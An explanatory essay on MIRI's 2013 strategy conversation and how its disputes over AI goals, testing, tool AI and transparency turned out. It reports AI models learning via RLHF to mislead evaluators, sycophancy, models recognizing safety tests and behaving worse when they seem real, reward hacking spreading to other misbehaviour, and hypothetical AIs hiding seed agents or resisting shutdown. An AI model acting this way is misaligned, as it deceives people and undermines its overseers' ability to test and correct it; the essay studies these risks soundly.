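# MIRI's strategy conversation with Steinhardt, Karnofsky and Amodei (held 2013, published 2014) and how its disagreements turned out

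## The meeting of October 2013 and what was published

On 27 October 2013, five people met to discuss the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studied how a highly capable artificial intelligence might harm humanity and what could prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow, and Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, spoke for MIRI. The other three thought MIRI's strategy was mistaken, or at least poorly explained. They were Holden Karnofsky, co-CEO of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a biophysics postdoc also at Stanford. All three belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. On 13 January 2014, MIRI published a 62-page edited transcript and a summary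 of twelve disagreements.

Four of the twelve concern how an AI gets its goals and whether testing can show that it has the right ones. Four more concern AI systems that serve as tools or only answer questions, how much early systems would shape later ones, and whether people could see how AI systems work internally. The other four concern whether academics would take up the problem and how MIRI should present it to them. Nearly all of this was prediction, since AI of the kind under discussion did not exist in 2013.

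### The participants since 2013

Two of the critics now work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Amodei is its chief executive. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, he is also a director, and he and six other co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder business. Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, in *Fortune*). His wife is Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister. He works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as its voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks, and he led the development of version 3.0, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

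Steinhardt is an associate professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, and he co-founded and runs Transluce, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt*. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems. LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt* also lists a postdoc at OpenAI.

Yudkowsky is still at MIRI. MIRI's *Team* page lists him in the leadership as co-founder, and he also chairs its board. Muehlhauser left in 2015 for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that Karnofsky co-founded and that is now called Coefficient Giving. He leads its grants on AI governance and international policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*. He also sat on Anthropic's board until 2024, when Anthropic announced that he was stepping down to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO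 on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Anthropic executives favour Coefficient Giving, which will probably be one of two main channels for the charitable money from the Anthropic and OpenAI share sales.

Anthropic has ties to people on both sides of the 2013 argument. The company did not exist then, so no stake in it can have influenced the transcript, but the participants' interests may have influenced what they have said since. Amodei and Karnofsky now have a strong interest in the view that a company can build very powerful AI and keep it safe as it goes along. Yudkowsky's reputation is tied to the view that a company cannot do this.

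### Friendly AI and the critique of 2012

"Friendly AI" was MIRI's name for a very capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people. MIRI usually described goals with a utility function U, a rule that gives every possible outcome *o* a numerical score. For each available action *a*, an agent with such a function multiplies each outcome's score by the probability that the action leads to it, then adds up the results. It chooses the action with the highest total, Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*).

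This procedure doesn't settle what U should reward. The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose utility function counts paperclips. Given a choice between 400 paperclips for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or none, it takes the gamble, because the gamble yields 500 on average. If it could turn farmland, cities and people into paperclips, the same calculation would favour doing so. It need not hate anyone, because people do not appear in its utility function. Learning more about the world makes it better at making paperclips, but, as Yudkowsky remarked at the meeting, it "doesn't update to maximize something else".

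In 2012, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky published a critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, that set out the organization's argument as he understood it. Within perhaps 20 to 100 years, someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It will probably maximize a utility function, and humans will be unable to stop it. The things humans value are a tiny part of what a utility function could reward, so any function not designed with great care will be unfriendly. Somebody must therefore work out a theory of Friendliness before the first AGI exists, and either build that AGI themselves or pass the theory on to whoever does.

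Donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Institute, and Karnofsky advised them not to fund it. He wrote that even if its researchers had a formal argument that their AI was Friendly, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it, he would put the chance of catastrophe on switching the machine on above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He also complained that the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of software. Google Maps scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. It has no aim that tricking the user would serve, and he thought an AGI could work the same way. His remaining objection was that the Institute's scenario depended on a string of specific assumptions, above all a sudden jump to general intelligence. He put the chance above 90% that the distinction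 between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to look nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He also doubted the organization itself, citing its few impressive endorsements, its untested belief in its own superior rationality, and the theft of $118,803 from it in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, replied that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered "in clear argumentative writing". Karnofsky printed the reply at the top and counted it in the Institute's favour.

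In his critique, Karnofsky agreed that an all-powerful agent would very likely be a disaster. He denied that a theory worked out in advance could prevent this, and he concluded that if the Institute's work affected the risk of extinction at all, it would increase that risk.

### What MIRI was doing, and why

By October 2013 MIRI had taken its new name and, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, had put less effort into public outreach and moved its research to the mathematics of Friendly AI. It did much of this work at workshops, to which it invited people with technical training. When Karnofsky asked for an example, Muehlhauser described what Paul Christiano, a young theorist, had been doing since a workshop in November 2012. Christiano was developing a "probabilistic metamathematics", a way for a formal system to assign probabilities to mathematical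 statements, including statements about those probabilities. He had just given a talk on it at Harvard and was writing it up for a journal. MIRI was interested in such abstract questions because an AI that rewrites itself has to trust the result, and in logic this leads to a problem MIRI called the Löbian obstacle.

Karnofsky opened the meeting by admitting that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy, and that he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why. According to the full transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky answered that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem on its own and he did not expect that to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". To do that, MIRI had to find people who could map the theoretical problems between current knowledge and a Friendly AI, and raise enough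 money to pay them. His own next task was to write up a list of open problems as fast as he could, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook.

He also said the results would be useful only to a project that had cared about safety from the start, far more than any AI project then did. He had never had much hope of handing theorems to some AGI project 30 years later, just before it destroyed the world, and making its machine safe that way. The project that used the results did not have to be MIRI's, but MIRI was therefore looking for people to do research, and much less for people to influence others.

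Muehlhauser's reasons only partly overlapped with these. He said Yudkowsky's expectations were concentrated on certain developments, while his own were more spread out. He too thought somebody had to start making technical progress, since nobody else would. But he also expected the research to answer strategic questions that could not be settled "from a philosopher's chair", such as how many designs close to a Friendly AI would be worse than a paperclip maximizer. In his experience, technical problems attracted abler people than strategy did, and he wanted those people to think about strategy as well. He was starting a reading group on the draft of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and bringing in some workshop participants. He also said that academics were more interested in technical work and that other groups had taken over much of what MIRI used to do. He named the Center for Applied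 Rationality (which taught reasoning skills), the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

Unlike Yudkowsky's case, this one still holds if MIRI never gets near building anything, but it is harder to test. Workshops that produced no usable theory could still have been worthwhile in Muehlhauser's view if they brought in good people or taught them something about the larger problem.

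Karnofsky then asked three questions. Should MIRI plan mainly to build a Friendly AI itself, perhaps with a partner, or to publish work that anyone could use? Was work on its technical problems likely to be valuable either way? And was it engaging the right community? In the rest of the conversation, the last question became largely about whether MIRI should try to involve academia, and which parts of it. Steinhardt was already unsure whether mathematicians had the best skills for the job, and he did not accept that reflection, roughly an AI's reasoning about itself, was a well-acknowledged problem in the field.

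He and Amodei also asked whether safety has to be built in from the ground up. Muehlhauser had compared the problem to autopilot software, where engineers who need guarantees about how a program will behave choose a different architecture from engineers who want something that works with little effort. He thought the quickest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in a system's development they can add it. Building it in from the beginning would take the least technical work but the most outreach, because the builders would have to be persuaded before they began.

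Amodei asked Yudkowsky to imagine that Google had built a vision system with roughly the abilities of the human visual cortex, using statistical methods that nobody fully understood from the inside. Would he put it into a Friendly AI? Yudkowsky said he would be "basically happy" to, provided the learning algorithm was reasonably well understood and the module only formed beliefs about the world. He worried about components that choose actions, and most of all about those that can change the system's own code, where one error could permanently distort its purpose. He thought someone who started with a safe overall design could be relaxed about many of the components, but he was much more pessimistic about fitting a safe design onto a finished conglomerate of them. He and Amodei were closer than the phrase "from the ground up" suggests, and they mainly disagreed about whether a powerful AI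 would have an overall design that anyone had chosen.

### The making of the record

MIRI recorded and transcribed much of the conversation, then edited and paraphrased the text to make it clearer and shorter and to keep some of the content private. The published transcript is a reliable guide to what each person argued and in what order, but not to their exact words, so quotations from it may contain an editor's wording.

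Steinhardt drafted the summary. Yudkowsky felt it expressed his view badly on several points and sent back his own versions. Steinhardt kept his original statements and added Yudkowsky's replies mostly unchanged, rather than working with him on a text that would satisfy both sides. Yudkowsky later edited those replies. Muehlhauser turned the result into a shared document and checked several points with the others. They dropped a couple of points because they could not agree on the phrasing, and MIRI published the summary once all five were content with it. MIRI does not mention any such approval for the transcript.

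As a result, Yudkowsky's positions in the summary are in his own words, while those of Karnofsky and Amodei began as Steinhardt's account of them. The critics' entries also tend to include less reasoning. For one of Yudkowsky's main examples of how an AI could go wrong, the summary records only that this class of failure seems implausible to Steinhardt and Amodei, though they argue the point at length in the transcript. The summary is most useful for establishing that a disagreement existed and that both sides recognized it, while the reasons are in the transcript. Because some points were dropped over wording, a topic's absence from the list of twelve does not mean that the five agreed on it.

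One exchange shows why Yudkowsky wanted to write his own entries. Amodei asked whether it was fair to describe the dispute as one between Steinhardt, who wanted to think in statistical terms, and Yudkowsky, who wanted formal proofs. Steinhardt said that was his impression of the debate. Yudkowsky objected that he did not favour formal systems as people then used them, and that logic was a bad fit for the outside world. He wanted proofs about how an AI reasons and changes itself, with probabilities for everything else. His entry in the published summary accordingly calls for "lawful probabilistic reasoning" and a transparent utility function, and does not mention proof.

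Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again on 16 January 2014, three days after the summary of the October meeting appeared, and this time he wrote the summary himself. In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, he gave his preliminary view that the risk of human extinction was a neglected cause and said he expected to put some money into it. He said that he and MIRI still did not "see eye to eye" on AI, and he traced this to their previous conversation. Yudkowsky asked whether their different views of how AI would develop were enough to explain the whole disagreement, and Karnofsky thought it possible.

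## Can training and testing give an AI the right goals?

Yudkowsky worried most about the parts of an AI that can change its own code, partly because each change brings a new risk. If every rewrite had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals would have about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of surviving 1,000 rewrites. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, he asks for a core that "always works, because it is like theorem-proving", so that the risk does not build up.

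He wanted a proof that the AI would keep revising its probabilities soundly after changing itself. He noted that chip designers were already relying more on proof and less on testing over time.

According to MIRI's summary, Steinhardt thought that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI and that statistical ones could be very robust without strong assumptions. His example was the brain, which keeps working after losing a part and has no small core that makes all the decisions. Yudkowsky replied that brains cope with the kinds of change they have met before, and gave high-fructose corn syrup as an example of a change they had not met.

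Steinhardt was right about which methods would scale. The leading AI systems are now neural networks, which programmers train on data instead of writing by hand. Nobody has produced the kind of proof about them that Yudkowsky wanted, so developers depend heavily on the testing he distrusted.

### What a clean test record guarantees

His argument against relying on tests has four premises:

1. A statistical guarantee covers only cases drawn in the same way as the tests.
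2. Superintelligence would change conditions that had never varied before.
3. The world corrects an AI's false beliefs, but it does not correct its values.
4. What humans approve of includes being fooled, so an AI that learns to predict or win approval also learns ways of fooling people.

Yudkowsky said he trusted a statistical guarantee within its stated terms. If a process really is the same each time and has worked 1,000 times in a row, he would give it less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on the next try. Laplace's rule for estimating such chances, (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), gives 1 in 1,002.

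A more cautious tester would ask how high the true failure rate *p* could plausibly be after 1,000 successes in a row. The chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. So the tester can be 95% confident only that the system fails less than about 3 times in 1,000. To establish the 99.99999% reliability that Yudkowsky mentioned, or one failure in 10 million, with the same confidence, the tester would need about 30 million trials without a failure, compared with 29 for 90% reliability.

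Yet Yudkowsky doubted that testing could get a superintelligence even to 90%. His main objection was that every trial would take place before the AI became superintelligent, whether there were 29 trials or 30 million. The results would put an upper bound on its failure rate only under those conditions. Using them to estimate the rate afterwards would require a reason to think the two rates were related, and that reason would have to come from understanding the system.

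Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers prove some properties, test others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt disliked the comparison because Mars is a very restricted environment. He argued that an AI on Earth meets new conditions all the time, so a design that could not handle them would fail early.

### The smiling faces

Yudkowsky's main example was an AI that maximizes smiles, though its programmers know only that it has made people happy the last 10,000 times. As long as it can produce smiles only by making people happy, nobody can tell that happiness isn't its goal. Once it is powerful enough to cover everything in smiley faces, it does that instead, and people are no longer happy.

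Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". Amodei added that the AI would need a detailed model of what causes smiles to make people smile at all, and that it seemed weird for anyone to give such a sophisticated system such a brittle goal. Yudkowsky answered that the AI understood the difference between happiness and a smiley face perfectly well. He said it achieved its goal both before and after the change, and that the programmers, not the AI, had misunderstood.

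Amodei then suggested that many of the AIs capable of ending the world would first make some disabling mistake about how the world works, so safety and competence would tend to go together. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said that a working AI doesn't have to be safe. If a fault makes an AI believe that things fall upward, its predictions fail and the healthy parts of the system can detect the error. But when a fault changes a tenth of its utility function, he argued, "reality doesn't bite back", so the other nine-tenths get no evidence that anything is wrong.

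The critics' reply is convincing for an AI with crude beliefs, but less so for the smile maximizer, which passes every test because its beliefs are accurate. The critics could still dispute whether training would ever produce such a goal, and in 2013 neither side had much evidence about that.

### Natural categories

The argument moved to whether an AI would pick up human values anyway while learning about people. Yudkowsky called a category natural if a learner forms it just by trying to predict things. His example of an unnatural category was "person" as applied to Terri Schiavo. She was a Florida woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents fought for years in court over removing her feeding tube. An AI could predict everything about her body, and everything her relatives would do, without settling whether she was a person.

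Amodei thought that a crack addict's brain works very differently from the brain of someone living a fulfilled life. Yudkowsky agreed that the two would think differently and that an AI would model their dopamine neurons and habits of thought. But he saw no reason it would need to sort everyone into fulfilled and unfulfilled to make its predictions. He expected it to have a category for whatever makes humans say "Yay", which would include all the ways to fool them into saying it.

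Steinhardt made two claims that need separate tests. He thought an AI would form concepts for the things people care about, if only to predict what people would do. For example, someone who agrees after careful thought behaves differently from someone who agrees after an emotional appeal. A person's "actual desires" might be one of a thousand such concepts. But he also said that nothing would connect those concepts to the AI's actions, which was close to Yudkowsky's view.

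Language models, which learn by predicting text, have largely confirmed the claim about concepts. They can explain why people disagreed about Schiavo and how addiction differs from fulfilment. They learn these categories from text in which people have already used them, whereas Yudkowsky had in mind a paperclip maximizer that studies people to get them out of the way. But language models are the case developers actually face. Yudkowsky also expected commercial AI to stay "well below human levels of abstraction", but it did not.

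Matthew Barnett drew a stronger conclusion in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). MIRI had often described two hard tasks: specifying a function that scores outcomes roughly as a person would, and making an AI care about that function. Barnett argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had made the first task look much easier. Anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good or bad and get an answer about as sensible as an average person's, and it usually did what its users meant instead of what they literally said. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had ever expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

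Yudkowsky replied that at no point since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would give a thumbs-up. He said the complexity of human values mattered because all of it had to get into the AI's preferences, which are separate from its predictions. Rob Bensinger of MIRI compared Barnett's proposal to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good, which is also a short instruction but one that nobody thinks solves the problem. Another commenter objected that a language model, unlike a stranger on the phone, can be part of the AI itself and have access to everything the AI knows.

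Barnett was right that something had changed. Bensinger had acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect such language ability so early. In 2013, Yudkowsky had denied that a paperclip maximizer would have any natural category for what people really want. But Barnett's evidence concerns what a model can tell people when they ask. Yudkowsky thought the rise of language models was a small reason for hope, but that the success of deep learning in general was a far larger reason for worry, because nobody understands what large neural networks are doing inside.

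### Training on human approval

Someone still had to connect the AI's concepts to its actions. Steinhardt expected commercial pressure to help, since people would want AI to pursue goals too complicated to write down. He mentioned programs that watched a person drive and inferred which kinds of road the driver preferred, although the programmers had labelled the kinds of road beforehand. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general problem, Steinhardt said he didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky expected that to still be true in 30 years.

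Amodei sketched a proposal in which an AI would keep explaining its output to people and asking them whether the steps made sense, so that it could draw on their values without anyone writing them down. Yudkowsky's answer to plans that kept humans in the loop was "You're doomed, it will manipulate you". Steinhardt agreed with him at least that "use humans to supervise the AI" was not yet a concrete plan.

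It became one in less than four years, when Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). A person watches two short clips of an AI's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score *r*, so that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B is e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. The AI then learns to behave in ways that earn high scores. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours of human work, or roughly $36 at the US minimum wage.

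This family of methods, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way to turn a language model into an assistant. It is also the best reply to the premise that nothing corrects an AI's values, since trainers correct them by marking down bad behaviour. But trainers can only mark what they see, so an AI that behaves well for some other reason gets the same marks as one with good values. In 2013 Amodei had imagined people checking the AI's reasons step by step. The 2017 method had them judge its behaviour instead, because <!-- -->those judgments are easier to collect, although behaviour is also easier for an AI to fake.

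Wen, Zhong, Steinhardt and six colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, while ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code.

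RLHF raised people's approval rate for the models' answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. People also became worse at catching errors. With a reward model built for the question-answering task, they accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. Their acceptance rate for wrong programs rose by 18 points. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write code that was harder to read but passed the simple checks people tended to run.

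Nobody had asked for this behaviour, so it strongly supports Yudkowsky's fourth premise. The main limits of this evidence are that the models were small, the judges had little time, and the models were rewarded for programs that passed the two simplest tests, which was only a stand-in for human judgement. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that had found deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on this unplanned kind.

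The same problem appeared publicly in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering users and agreeing with nearly anything. OpenAI said afterwards that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its usual evaluations and trials with users had looked good. An assistant that flatters people because flattery earns approval is a mild version of the smile maximizer, and it still worked well enough to be a popular product. But people noticed the problem and OpenAI could withdraw the update, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about a system that can no longer be withdrawn.

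### Tests that a model recognizes

The calculation with 1,000 trials assumes that the tests resemble real use. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei reports that this assumption has begun to fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that it was being tested during some of Anthropic's safety tests before release. Anthropic's researchers also altered the internal workings of a test model so that it would treat an evaluation as real, and it behaved worse, though Amodei doesn't say by how much. He concludes that testing before release is much less certain if models can behave well just for the test. Even 30 million clean trials would then show only how a model acts when it thinks someone is checking. Yudkowsky had expected the assumption to fail with superintelligence, but a milder form of the problem appeared earlier.

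Another of Anthropic's experiments used real training environments in which a model could cheat. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, but it did, and it then began to misbehave in other, unrelated ways. Amodei thinks this happened because Claude had concluded that it was a "bad person". The researchers fixed the problem by instead telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the environments. Few people would have predicted either the failure or the fix from theory. Yudkowsky can cite the failure as evidence, since training spread the misbehavior far beyond cheating, while his critics can cite the fix, which came from experimenting on a real system.

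Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that bad personas of this kind have in practice been the main problem with the goals models acquire. He is now less worried that models trained purely to predict text will turn into agents with aims of their own. They have stayed predictors even at large scale, and he puts the risk at 1–5%, down from 5–10%.

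### The two positions now

In 2013 Amodei found failures like the smiling faces implausible. He now writes that training probably contains a vast number of traps, and that some may become evident only when it is too late. He thinks these traps are especially likely to appear as AI goes from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because it will then be able to do many more things, including deceiving people. This is very close to what Yudkowsky called context change.

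Amodei still disagrees about what to expect by default. He rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", and thinks people who do not build AI systems put far too much trust in tidy arguments. He says the pessimists assume that an AI will pursue one narrow goal with perfect consistency. Anthropic's researchers find instead that models take on a range of humanlike personas from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these. Anthropic therefore trains Claude on a long document that describes a good character and explains the reasons behind it. Amodei is fairly optimistic that this will carry over to new situations, but says there is no way to know for sure, so he also wants other safeguards, such as inspecting the model's internals.

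Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI predict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would kill everyone if it were built, and they want governments to make sure that nobody builds one. For *What Dario Amodei Misses in "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Shapira interviewed Harlan Stewart, who works on communications at MIRI but spoke for himself. Stewart complained that Amodei had argued against people who think doom is inevitable, when the real question is whether the risk is high enough to justify changing course. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone built a superintelligence with current methods. His overall estimate was lower, between 60% and 90%, mainly because people might decide not to build it. Zvi adds in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei considers only modest gains in capability, up to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter",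 and writes as though progress would mostly stop there.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected that the book's theory cannot be falsified. They have a point, because if only a superintelligence can test the theory, good behaviour from today's models will never count against it. By the same reasoning, the flattery and cheating seen in today's models are not much evidence for it. Amodei's evidence from current systems has a similar weakness, since he too expects conditions to change at the point that matters most.

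Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, takes a position between the two in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with motives unlike a human's might still be reliable enough outside the conditions of its training. But he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such an AI once it is smarter than people, and he shares their alarm that anyone would need to try.

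## Could advanced AI remain a tool that people question and inspect?

If nobody can be sure what goals an AI has learned, one option is to build an AI that never acts on them. Karnofsky suggested this in 2012, using Google Maps as his example, and called it tool AI. A similar idea is the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. At the 2013 meeting, the five participants argued about whether anyone could build a very capable system of either kind, and whether people could safely rely on what it told them.

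### Planning without acting

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his proposal, which distinguishes a tool from an agent. An agent carries out the action it has calculated, while a tool only does the calculation. Programmers can leave out the step of carrying out the action in practically all existing software, so Karnofsky thought people should picture AGI as a tool by default. He expected such a tool to help so much with Friendly AI that it would probably make earlier theory on the subject moot.

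He held to that last point in 2013. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, he agreed that people would have to solve the philosophical problems, but found it "kind of weird" to try before AI had given them better tools. He wanted to wait for a laboratory in which they could experiment on a real AI. He put the chance of success without such a tool at basically zero, and thought the problem might still be "almost impossibly hard" with one.

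Amodei was more interested in how the system would work internally. He found it hard to imagine a capable AI that did not compare alternatives and choose among them, but he thought such an AI could still aim at little more than printing an answer on a screen.

Yudkowsky said an oracle with no goals at all might be possible, but would take 50 more years of development than Friendly AI. He thought people could build almost anything in 200 years, even a superintelligence that did not believe there was a number between 16 and 18. He expected people and AIs to build advanced AI together, and he asked how an AI without goals could have design goals. Steinhardt and Amodei answered that compilers and proof assistants already help programmers.

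Steinhardt summarised Yudkowsky's opinions according to where a system's goals were. A system with goals both inside it and in its outward behaviour was dangerous, one with goals only on the inside was incoherent, and one with neither was safe but too slow to build. Yudkowsky changed the last description to "safe but hard to make". Amodei's answer-printing planner had goals only on the inside, so it was the kind of system Yudkowsky considered incoherent. Yudkowsky gave little argument for this beyond saying that powerful systems choose among paths by where they lead, and that low-level goals without high-level ones made no sense to him.

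### Safeguards and convergent instrumental goals

Yudkowsky's fuller argument against tools that plan relied on convergent instrumental goals, which are aims that help with almost any final goal. More computers would help an AI make paperclips or cure diseases, and being switched off would stop it from doing either. He counted manipulating people as another such goal. He compared blocking these goals one at a time to whack-a-mole, because designers could block any particular one but many others would remain. He saw no way to solve the problem without giving the AI the right values or finding some other "amazing solution".

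Suppose that people ask a planning tool for code to run a protein facility that will help them cure malaria. The code would do the job, but it also contains the seed of a small AI, because that is another way to reach the same goal. The tool doesn't exactly hide this, but its explanation is too hard to follow, and it labels the component "malaria curing efficiency modulator". The users run the code anyway.

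Amodei thought they would catch it by asking the tool for forecasts with and without the small AI, which would sooner or later differ. Yudkowsky agreed that people who read the forecasts might notice, unless someone had limited the tool to forecasting a year ahead to try to prevent long-term plans. Steinhardt found that a strange objection. Yudkowsky answered that everyone had a favourite safeguard and that the safeguards contradicted one another.

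Amodei suggested letting the tool remember as little as possible. Google Maps, for example, can forget the last request and calculate a new route from wherever the driver is now. In reply, Yudkowsky described an AI that designs an aircraft wing, loses its memory and then designs the rest of the aircraft to fit. He argued that whatever made it manipulative the first time would still be there the second time. Amodei then proposed judging the AI by whether its plans took account of how people would respond to its output. This is a clearer standard than "no manipulation", though Yudkowsky doubted that a capable system would leave something so useful out of its reasoning.

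Amodei also said that people who were only asking questions could always switch the machine off. Yudkowsky imagined them first asking what would happen if they switched it off, and getting the answer that nanobots would consume the Earth in 19 years. Amodei said they should still switch it off unless they had very high confidence in its concepts, values and honesty. Steinhardt said that without this confidence, even using the machine as an oracle was dangerous. His point is a problem for his own side, because an oracle's answers are of little use to people who can't believe them. Steinhardt thought a tool was harder to get right than Amodei supposed, but more feasible than Yudkowsky did.

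### Transparency, and the networks that "lost"

Most of Amodei's replies assumed that people could read what the AI was computing. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called this the "linchpin" of the debate, since it was a question about AI systems whose answer could change Yudkowsky's mind. Yudkowsky was less willing to treat it as decisive. He said more effort would not be enough unless AI turned out to be inherently easy to read.

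Karnofsky added that developers' desire for transparency also mattered. According to Yudkowsky, AI researchers first look for methods that perform well and only afterwards try to understand them. If that proves hard, they give up and use the methods anyway. Steinhardt thought performance and understanding advanced together, because people have to debug what they build. Yudkowsky gave the example of a bank's neural network that rejected loan applicants with typically Black names, although it was not supposed to use race. He said he had once suggested this to Bostrom as a far-fetched case, and that something very similar had later happened.

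He and Amodei had the impression that researchers cared more about transparency than they had 20 or 30 years before. Yudkowsky associated neural networks with the earlier period, when people admired systems they did not understand. "They're still there but they lost, right?" he asked. Steinhardt answered, "What? No, neural networks are the hottest thing around." Yudkowsky brought up deep belief networks, a type he considered much less mysterious, and Steinhardt told him they were the same thing rebranded.

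Steinhardt was right, and the evidence was already available when the group met in 2013. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) traces much of the excitement about neural networks to a paper that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published in 2012. But Steinhardt then agreed with Yudkowsky that researchers now liked theoretical justifications and transparent internals, and the networks that took over the field had neither.

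Yudkowsky's claim about priorities has held up much better than his remark about neural networks. In the 2015 notes, the critics say that work on transparency is "fairly limited" compared with work on accuracy. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) says that when a model summarizes a document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses one word over another. Companies sell such models anyway, though Amodei mentions mortgage assessments as an exception, because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. Yudkowsky misjudged which method would succeed, but the success of neural networks made his worry about transparency more serious.

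### What people can now see inside a model

Contrary to what Yudkowsky's description would suggest, researchers kept trying to understand neural networks. Olah started one of the first systematic efforts to work out their internal mechanisms, and Anthropic made this a central part of its research. Amodei explains in his essay that most single neurons in a language model respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas, because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A technique called a sparse autoencoder finds combinations of neurons that each correspond to one concept, such as music that expresses discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million of these "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3% of those in Sonnet.

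Features affect what a model does. When researchers amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Features also activate one another in chains called circuits. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to Austin. When a model writes poetry, researchers can see it planning its rhymes. This is a modest example of what Amodei described in 2013, a system that plans internally but only outputs text. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that he was talking about much more powerful systems.

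Anthropic also tried these methods on the practical problem of finding faults in a model. One team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But they knew the model had a fault, and people examining a new model wouldn't know that.

Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei would "bet strongly" on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also wrote that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so by his dates powerful AI may well arrive before such a tool. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a reply by someone who used to share his hopes, disputes that this research is a realistic path to highly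 reliable safeguards. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK's AI Security Institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee, in some ways faster than the researchers had expected.

By the standards of the 2013 conversation, transparency has turned out to be possible but not easy. Yudkowsky had said that only easy transparency would make Friendly AI much easier than he expected, so later progress gives him little reason to change his mind.

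### From answers to actions

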